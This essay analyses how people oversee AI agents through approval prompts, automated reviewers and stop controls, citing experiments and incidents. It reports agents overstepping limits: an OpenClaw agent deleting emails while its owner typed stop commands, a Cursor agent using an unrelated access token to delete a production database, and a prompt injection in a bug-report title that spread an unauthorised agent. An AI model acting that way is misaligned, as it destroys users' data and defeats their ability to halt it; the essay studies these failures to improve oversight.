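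Until someone settles these points, a company could fit a stop button to a thousand agents that nobody has time to watch and claim, with some justification, that humans retain control of them. To meet the guardrail, the company would also have to show that somebody can tell when an agent goes wrong. The government has not yet explained what evidence would be enough.

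## Approving actions before they run

If Dana's firm required her to approve each refund, she could refuse a bad one without stopping the rest. But this would protect the firm only if she read what she approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about six in seven people in an experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

### How a gate holds an action

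An application with an approval gate checks each tool call against its rules before running it. The rules allow some calls to run immediately, block others, and require the user's approval for the rest. When a call needs approval, the application stores it, shows the user a description and waits. If the user approves, the application runs the stored call. If the user refuses, it returns the refusal to the model, which then chooses another step. OpenAI uses the same arrangement for tasks triggered by events, such as the arrival of a new email. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user has reviewed it, even if that takes hours.

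In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the software around a model its harness and count approval gates as part of it. Users can easily miss that a gate therefore covers only actions taken through its own harness. For example, Todoist, a to-do list service, tells customers that the request to approve each change comes from ChatGPT and that Todoist has no setting for it. Another program with access to the same account would follow its own approval rules, or none.

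Designers also have to decide which calls need approval. The rule can depend on the type of action. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent, Work, that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. A rule can also depend on where the action takes place. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, describes a mode in which the coding agent Codex edits files freely inside one workspace but asks before using the internet or leaving the workspace. Mistral's rule will produce a lot of prompts for someone who updates records all day. The Codex rule produces fewer, but the agent can ruin everything inside the workspace without asking.

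In ChatGPT, the user sees a card that describes the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI, the user may be able to deny the action, allow it once, allow it along with future low-risk actions, or always allow actions of this kind. OpenAI does not offer "always allow" for actions that need additional safety review or to members of managed workspaces. Anthropic's browser agent asks for approval before downloading a file, entering sensitive information or granting an authorization, even on sites where the user has chosen "always allow".

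### Confirmations that depend on the model

A developer can easily require approval for each call to a tool named send_email. Requiring approval is much harder when the agent operates a browser using screenshots and a cursor, because the code that carries out the clicks receives much the same instruction for one that sends an email as for any other. This is probably why OpenAI trained its browser agents to ask for confirmation themselves.

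OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early attempt at approving actions before they run. OpenAI tested Operator without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected users to set. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, and a user could have undone eight within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder and ordered the wrong food.

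OpenAI then trained the model to ask before finalizing actions that affect the outside world. For example, it would ask before sending an email it had drafted. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by approximately 90%. If the model asks 92% of the time, a 90% reduction requires the user to catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked about (0.90 ÷ 0.92). The figures come from different tests, so the calculation is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI measured how often the model asks and largely assumed that users would catch the mistakes.

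Later versions asked for approval about as often. OpenAI reported a rate of 94% for Operator's next model, which asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91.0% for Operator's successor and says this is an underestimate because of limitations in the test. For critical actions, the successor asked before 100% of financial transactions and permission changes and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

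These are very good rates for a trained habit, but the habit can fail under conditions that the test did not include, and an attacker will try to create them. In the same tests, the model without its other safeguards resisted only 67% of browser attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data. A software gate holds the call even when a prompt injection has completely taken over the model. An instruction typed by the user is weaker than training. The AI researcher Summer Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting, and it deleted her emails anyway.

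AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that when the agent seeks feedback and the user does not respond, it can in some cases proceed automatically. This may be harmless when the question is which font to use, but when the agent asks about a payment, it should treat silence as a refusal.

OpenAI added a safeguard called watch mode for sensitive sites, such as email and banking. It pauses the agent when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. Software enforces the pause, so it does not depend on the model. But watch mode cannot detect whether a user who is present is paying attention. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still lists confirmations and watch mode among the agent's safeguards. It also warns that they do not eliminate all risks and advises against vague requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

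### Approval in Dots and ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's Dots combine several kinds of control. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones*, an automated system called Auto-review checks certain actions before they run. Some actions need the user's confirmation. The user must personally complete others, such as changing a password or moving money between financial accounts. This last rule is stricter than requiring confirmation because the Dot cannot take the final step even if a careless user would have approved it.

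Dots also share plugin permissions with ChatGPT and Codex, so someone who pressed "always allow" during an ordinary chat may have given the same permission to a Dot that works overnight. This is convenient, but the user made the choice while they were there to watch.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests telling a Dot never to send a message until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients, and adds that approving one message does not approve the next. Both points are sensible, but they are still instructions to a model, and the article warns that asking a Dot to respect privacy is different from restricting its access. A user who wants a firm guarantee should also change the app's permissions.

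ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 for some US subscribers, has a much stronger approval step. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, the user sees the merchant, items, total cost and chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports that the payment network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, only after the user approves. The agent never holds the real card details. If the user refuses, no substitute number is issued, so even a hijacked agent cannot complete the purchase through the Wallet. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) compares the security check to the one in Meta's agent, Muse.

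The fingerprint proves who approved the purchase, but that person may not have noticed that the quantity was 12 instead of one. The Wallet also protects only purchases made through it. Tom's Guide points out that a Dot can make approved purchases with cards that the user has already saved on shops' websites, and those cards work without a new number from the payment network.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

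The largest body of data on how people answer approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, run without a prompt. This includes 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were almost as broad, such as one allowing every command that starts the programming language Python. The share of users with standing rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned prompts off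 or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Many people may click through approval prompts by reflex, as Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests, but the rate alone is poor evidence for this. Even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything when the system is rarely wrong, which is also why the agreement test under the GDPR is weak. The refusals are little help in judging attention either. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a 3% rejection rate means 30 refusals for every dangerous prompt, so most refusals would have to be about something else, such as a command that was harmless but unhelpful.

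People also have many innocent reasons to approve requests. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes approving the same low-risk updates to project records every time and asks for a way to stop the prompts. The user may understand these requests perfectly well and approve them all because they are all fine.

The rejection rate for plans shows that the same users are willing to say no, but it doesn't show whether they pay attention when approving individual commands either. A person can reject a safe plan because it is too complicated or uses the wrong library, whereas most individual commands in a good plan give nobody a reason to object. Measuring attention requires showing people requests they should reject.

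### The planted command

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would approve a clearly dangerous command. It hired them through a research vendor, and they worked in a test environment set up for the study. They knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was false, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

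The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier that checks each tool call, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Both blocked 137 commands, and both allowed the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
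|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943. If the testers' catches had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it missed, but they caught six. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the result suggests that commands that get past the software also tend to get past people.

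The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue and with older research on vigilance. But fatigue can explain only part of the problem, because fresh testers already missed about 83% of dangerous commands. The decline may also partly reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Unless the swap was timed at random, they could be the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

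### How much the experiment can bear

Anthropic had an interest in the result. It commissioned the test, built the classifier that won, and published the figures in the post announcing that classifier as the default for most subscribers. In the same post, it advertised that teams using the classifier ship about 25% more code changes. This is more a reason to want an independent replication than to dismiss the counts, because an outside vendor recorded them and the gap is very wide. Even if ordinary developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch only 41%.

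The choice of testers matters more, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a folder had been deleted. A developer with three years of work on the disk might check more carefully. But a deadline and a habit of trusting the tool might also make that developer less careful than the testers, who knew that somebody was judging them. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 13.6% as the general rate at which people notice danger, even though the sampling uncertainty is only about two percentage points either way.

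Each tester saw only one planted command, which avoided putting people on their guard as a second or third would have. But with one observation per person, the average can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a company should choose its reviewers carefully, and in the second it should choose carefully which prompts to show them. The decline within sessions suggests that each person's attention does vary to some extent.

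Anthropic also gives no count of the harmless commands that the testers and the classifier stopped. A high catch rate is impressive only if the reviewer still lets ordinary work through, since software that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this test.

Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for severity and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a working company database. Actions that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The rate was lower with the automated reviewer at every severity level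 Anthropic tested.

This answers the complaint about artificial tasks, but the comparison has other weaknesses. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. The use of flagged sessions may also skew the sample. If a session can be flagged because the classifier blocked something, the automated group will contain more sessions in which no harm occurred. Finally, users in manual mode could have a standing rule that let any Python command run without review, whereas the automated mode ignores such broad rules. Some of the harm in the manual sessions may therefore come from commands that nobody approved individually. The figures are broadly consistent with the experiment, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

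### A day with 200 prompts

Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Both numbers are invented, though Anthropic does mention dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day. The developer would then see one dangerous prompt every five days on average. If she catches 13.6% of them, she approves the other 86.4%, or about one every six days.

Without the gate, a dangerous command would run every five days. The gate lengthens that interval by less than a day, and she clicks nearly 1,160 times for each dangerous command she lets through. Fatigue hardly changes the result. If she caught 17% of dangerous commands, her early-session rate, she would approve one every 6.0 days. At her late-session rate of 5%, she would approve one every 5.3 days. A reviewer that caught 89% would let one through about every 45 days.

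Many dangerous approvals would probably do no lasting damage, because the developer has backups or the command fails. The example also assumes that her attention stays the same however often dangerous commands appear. Still, it is hard to find plausible numbers that make this a good use of her time.

If Operator's users had been no better at spotting mistakes than Anthropic's testers, confirmations would have removed about an eighth of the risk from mistakes (0.92 × 0.136), far less than OpenAI's figure of nine-tenths. Operator's users might well have done better, since an email to the wrong person is easier to spot than a destructive shell command, but someone would need to measure whether they did.

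### How practitioners decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

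One interviewee who reads each approval request called the work exhausting. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. A third worried about permissions at first, but noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Under time pressure, one interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

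People do, however, check some requests more closely than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected ones. Read-only access was easier to grant for 98.1%, while more than half would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. These rules of thumb are reasonable, and they suggest that an approval gate works best when the danger is easy to see in the request. But 31.8% said they check which file a request names, and 25.2% focus on the command or title, so an attacker could disguise a harmful command by giving it an ordinary name.

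All of this is self-reported by volunteers, many of whom the team found through professional contacts and online communities. People are generally poor judges of their own diligence, so the direction of the difference between 47.7% and 13.6% is not surprising. Its size doesn't measure self-deception, though, because Salerno's respondents and Anthropic's testers were different groups doing different things.

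The interviews also reveal a problem that a catch rate does not measure. One practitioner refused several requests while an agent was debugging a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he could not tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. A person who denies a request to read a password file may mean "don't read that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". The usual deny button cannot distinguish the two, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that it should.

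### Approving plans and approving actions

If people reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, there is a good argument for asking them to approve plans instead. Users know best what they want, and that is the knowledge they need to judge a plan. A user can see that an agent is about to reorganise the whole mailbox when he wanted one folder tidied. Judging whether a long shell command will delete the wrong directory takes technical knowledge, and software may be better at it.

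A plan is also easier to fix than finished work. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, because one early error can spoil everything after it.

An approved plan restrains the agent only if software checks each later action against it. Otherwise the agent can depart from the plan by mistake or because of a prompt injection on a web page it opens after the user agrees. One of Salerno's interviewees asked for a change to a single project, gave the agent access to the whole workspace, and found that it had changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed. A plan that named one project would have made the error easier to recognise, but would not have prevented it.

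Another experiment counts against relying on decisions made in advance. Yan, whose work Salerno and colleagues also summarise, asked 113 participants to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote standing policies about which consequences to allow. The policies blocked less overreach than either alternative, partly because participants set most of their rules to "ask". They therefore still had to make those decisions during the day, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

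Yan's result shows that moving a decision earlier achieves little if people use the opportunity to postpone it. It doesn't refute plan approval, because a standing policy differs from a plan for one task. But an agent following a sensible plan can still email the wrong Maria, so the person also needs to see each irreversible action before the agent takes it.

### Fewer gates with better explanations

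Asking the developer for approval less often might help her catch more dangerous commands. Suppose software could safely settle 195 of her 200 prompts and leave her five, including all the dangerous ones. One prompt in 25 would then be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. She would have time to read each one, and she would learn from experience that reading them was worthwhile. If she caught 60% of the dangerous commands, she would approve one every 12 or 13 days instead of every six. The 60% is a guess, because no experiment here establishes how well people review prompts when prompts are rare. This is the main gap in the argument.

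Approval prompts should also be more informative. Salerno and colleagues want them to show whether an action can be undone and how, since deleting a file with a backup is a different decision from deleting the only copy. They also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may have been tired. The Wallet's screen comes closer to this standard than most because it shows the shop, the goods, the price and the card to someone who knows what they meant to buy. A developer looking at a long command has no comparable summary unless somebody translates it into a sentence such as "This deletes the customer table, and there is no backup."

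Asking for approval less often creates a risk, because someone has to decide which actions are routine. Requiring approval only for emails and purchases would have covered two of Operator's five serious mistakes, the misdirected email and the wrong food order. It would have missed both removals of labels and the misdated medication reminder, which was perhaps the most dangerous of the five. Whether an action should require approval depends on its consequences for a particular person, which a short list of risky-sounding actions captures only roughly.

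The alternative to constant prompts doesn't always give users more control, either. Michael and Roesner, whose survey Salerno and colleagues cite, compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome approvals and automated decisions with limited transparency. Claude Code's new default combines the two to some degree, returning to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic argues that its classifier outperforms the typical user, but still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes Claude makes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. These positions are consistent if a person reviewing a few important changes is more careful than one clicking through hundreds of prompts, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

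Even well-designed approval steps may not stay in use. TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card* reports that OpenAI expects people eventually to delegate purchases by setting spending limits, categories of goods and time periods in advance. These limits are useful because they apply even when nobody is paying attention, but they mean the user no longer reviews each purchase. An agent with a $100 limit for kitchen goods could not buy a $900 coffee machine, but it could buy the wrong $90 one without asking.

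## Stopping actions after they have started

An approval gate holds an action for as long as a person needs to think about it. Once an action has started, the time to stop it is limited, so an off switch helps only if the person can use it in time. For example, if an agent orders the wrong coffee machine, its owner can still cancel the order if he notices the mistake before the shop ships it.

### The timing condition

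Stopping a system prevents a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to get the stop command through < time until the harm is complete

Both times start when the harmful action begins, so the time to notice includes any time the person spends looking at something else. Deciding means working out what is happening and whether it is bad enough to justify stopping it. Getting the command through means reaching a working switch and waiting for the software to carry out the command.

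Suppose an agent that should be sorting 1,000 messages starts deleting them, 20 every ten seconds. Its owner notices after 35 seconds, spends ten more confirming that it is a mistake, and needs another 15 to find the right window and close the program. By then the agent has run for a minute and deleted 120 messages, leaving 880. If the agent worked ten times faster, it would empty the mailbox in 50 seconds, ten seconds before the owner could stop it.

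When harm builds up message by message, stopping late is still better than not stopping, although the 880 surviving messages may not include the one the user needed. When a single call deletes a database, the harm is complete as soon as the server has carried out the call, so even a person who reacts quickly can't save any of the data.

Many owners of personal agents are asleep while their agents work. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on waking to find that his agent had done eight hours of work. In that time, even the slower agent in the example could delete 57,600 messages. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Goldman that he would let an agent track the news overnight but probably not answer customer feedback. The timing condition supports this distinction, because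 a bad news summary does no harm until he reads it, while a customer may read a bad reply at once.

### Effects that outlast the agent

An off switch stops an agent from making more calls, but it does not undo calls already made. If an agent is emailing customers one at a time, stopping it partway through the list spares the rest. But if it has handed the whole list to a mailing service in a single call, the service will keep sending after the agent stops. The person trying to stop the emails then has to work out which company is running the job and find its cancel button, if there is one, which adds to the time it takes to get the stop command through.

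Stopping an agent can also leave a task half-finished. If an agent is stopped while moving customer records between two databases, some customers may end up in both and some in neither. This is presumably why Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a system to halt in a safe state.

An agent may also pass work to other agents, and stopping it stops them only if a developer has arranged for the command to reach them. An attack on the coding assistant Cline is an extreme example. As Krebs on Security (2026) recounts, someone hid an instruction in the title of a bug report on 28 January 2026, and an AI system that sorted Cline's bug reports followed it. The attacker then exploited further weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's official update. As a result, thousands of computers ran a second agent, OpenClaw, with full system access and without their owners' consent. A developer who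 closed Cline at that point would have left OpenClaw running, and might not have known it was there.

Restarting the computer may not stop a task either. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes*, a September 2026 version lets "eligible interrupted tasks resume after a restart". This is useful after a power cut, but it could also resume a task that someone restarted the computer to end.

### Summer Yue's inbox

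OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on the user's computer and can manage email, run programs and take instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026, it deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, while she was telling it from her phone to stop.

In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle at once. According to Yue, compaction removed her instruction. Her explanation is plausible because compaction discards detail by design.

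Her screenshots are better evidence for what happened next. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout. One was labelled a "nuclear option" that would trash everything older than 15 February except messages on a keep list. Yue then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the machine.

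The size of the loss is uncertain. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, which is hard to reconcile with a command that spared recent messages and a list to keep. The agent's apology put the number of trashed and archived emails in the hundreds, but that text was generated by a model, and the figure is only as reliable as the record available to it. Mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so the permanent damage may have been small.

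The stop messages probably failed because the software did not recognise them as stop commands. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, released within days, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the messages that halt the agent, according to its release notes. If neither phrase was on the list when Yue typed it, the software would have treated her orders as ordinary conversation, which the model would process only when it reached them. This is an inference, as the notes don't mention Yue. Under the new version, a stop phrase must still stand alone, which suggests that her 6:02 message, "Stop don't do anything", might not work even now.

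Yue noticed the problem and decided what to do in about a minute. She needed at least two more minutes to get the stop command through, and managed it only by switching from her phone to her keyboard. Premise 1, that a person can halt the system, therefore held only at her keyboard. A stop message that a model has to read and act on is a request. Like a confirmation that the model writes for itself, it depends on the model behaving correctly. In some tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, but Yue's account can be explained without that.

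She called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident. That seems fair, though the test was a sensible precaution. It missed the problem because the small inbox never triggered the step that lost her instruction. The agent told her that it had saved a new rule to its memory, requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. This rule is another instruction to the model, like the one she had relied on before.

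### PocketOS's production database

Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, had no time to tell his AI agent to stop. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers depended on. Crane said in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

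Railway, the company hosting the database, confirmed the central facts. Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call volumeDelete, the API command that deletes a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's API ran the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it, although a user who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

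According to Crane, the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a problem with its credentials and set out to fix it by deleting a volume. He says it found the token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he had no idea it could also delete data. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this obvious. The nine-second figure also comes from Crane, as Railway's post gives no duration.

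The agent's "confession" drew the most attention but is the weakest evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every principle it was given. A model produces such an answer after the event, in response to an accusing question, so the answer may not describe what led to the deletion, though Crane treated it as the agent going on the record. The answer is better evidence of the rules in the agent's instructions, which Crane could compare with Cursor's published rules, than of why the agent broke them.

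Nobody could have met the timing condition here, because an onlooker would have had only nine seconds to read the command, realise that the volume's long identifier belonged to the live database, and act. Even then, closing Cursor would probably have achieved nothing, because Railway's server had already accepted the request. An approval gate would at least have given a person time to refuse.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Crane still did not know whether the data could be recovered. The newest backup he could find was three months old, so he restored that. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

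The data was recovered two days after the deletion, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane and Cooper both told ABC News that the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*), so most of the two days were spent reaching someone who could help. Railway had been keeping separate disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable, which may explain why Crane believed they were gone.

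He had good reason to believe it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a deletion on 13 April, a Railway employee (2026) told another customer that deleting a volume through the API was immediate and permanent. Crane's recovery was therefore partly luck, and other customers could not have counted on it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which gives people time to stop them.

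Computing also reports that many people blamed Crane, who had let an agent work where it could reach live data. He bears some responsibility, but his setup was ordinary. "Every tool we've built is for a human in the loop," he told ABC News. Railway's API had accepted the same command from ordinary scripts for years, and it relied on people to think about the command before putting it in a script.

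### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Abdelwahab writes that a human who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse. People can do that too. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American stockbroker Knight Capital ran for about 45 minutes while staff tried to repair it, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

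In the days before, Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when an order was full, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. The new orders accidentally switched it back on, and it kept sending orders to the market because it could not detect that the customers' orders were already full.

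From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, which made it hard to tell where each trade came from.

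Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too. By the end, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff noticed the problem early and presumably could have disconnected the system, but they spent most of the time deciding what to do. The SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, their hesitation is understandable, because the system normally carried at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have failed customers whose orders were going through correctly. It usually makes sense to understand a fault before disconnecting a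 system, but in this case each minute spent doing so cost about $10 million on average.

Disconnecting did not end the loss either. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of some shares and owed about $3.15 billion of others. It had wanted none of these positions and still had to close them.

The comparison with Knight concerns the people involved, since its software was not an AI agent and a language model might have behaved quite differently. Knight's staff were professionals at work who could see that something was wrong, and most owners of a personal agent do not have all of those advantages. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no automatic control that halted orders once losses or positions passed a set limit. With such a control, Knight would have decided when to stop trading before the emergency began.

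### How often people interrupt Claude Code

Reports of disasters are poor evidence of how often interruption works, because people seldom publicize the cases where they stopped an agent in time. The best evidence on ordinary use is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions in Claude Code.

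People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

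Anthropic concludes that users supervise differently as they gain experience. A beginner checks each action and rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters", not approving every action. This is plausible as a description of how people behave. The Decoder, a technology news site, drew a less favorable conclusion from the same data, that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

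Both readings fit the numbers, which are averages over many people. The two rates could rise together even if the users who approve everything in advance never interrupt and other users do all the interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from the rest at the start. A beginner can refuse a bad command at the prompt, but an experienced user who has turned the prompts off must interrupt to stop one, so some of the increase in interruptions may simply replace refusals.

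Why users interrupt matters more than how often they do. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted into categories, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections may well have prevented damage, but most of the interruptions look like ordinary collaboration.

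Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who reacts only as quickly as the mailbox owner did would often be too late to stop anything. Very long turns are getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These turns leave plenty of time to intervene, but few people will watch the screen throughout.

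Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic considers this an important form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. These questions are useful because the user doesn't have to notice a problem before the agent stops. But they depend on the model recognising its own uncertainty. The agent at PocketOS did not ask, even though it had a rule against destructive commands.

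Anthropic's most reassuring figures come from a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% (roughly 8,000 calls) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent making 200 calls a day would still make about 11 irreversible ones a week. Claude made these classifications as well, from single calls with little context, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. The cases above suggest that this judgement is hard, since the PocketOS deletion looked permanent even to the company's founder.

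### How developers divide the work of oversight

An interruption rate does not measure whether anyone was watching. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee coding agents and found four forms of oversight work.

| Form | When it happens | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
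| A priori control | Before the agent gets a task | Set permissions, wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete | Agents did not always follow the instructions |
| Co-planning | Before the agent starts work | Drafted plans with the agent, split tasks into small pieces | They could not tell in advance how much detail it needed |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Glanced at logs, paused or stopped it | Corrections during a run often failed |
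| Post hoc review | After the agent finishes | Read the changes, ran tests | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and more to reread after each fix |

They rarely monitored the agent in real time, which is the form of monitoring the off switch depends on. Most never made a point of looking at the agent's reasoning, and those who did skimmed it. They tended to suspect trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that was taking unusually long. This fits Anthropic's data, in which 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive, and it suggests that people can interrupt fairly often without monitoring much. But an unusually long run is a poor sign of the most dangerous actions, because a call that deletes a database finishes quickly.

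Developers who caught a problem during a run found it hard to correct. One said that giving the agent better context did not fix the problem, so he had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again. Restarting is only an annoyance when the agent is writing code, but an agent that has already messaged half the customers on a list could message them again if it started over.

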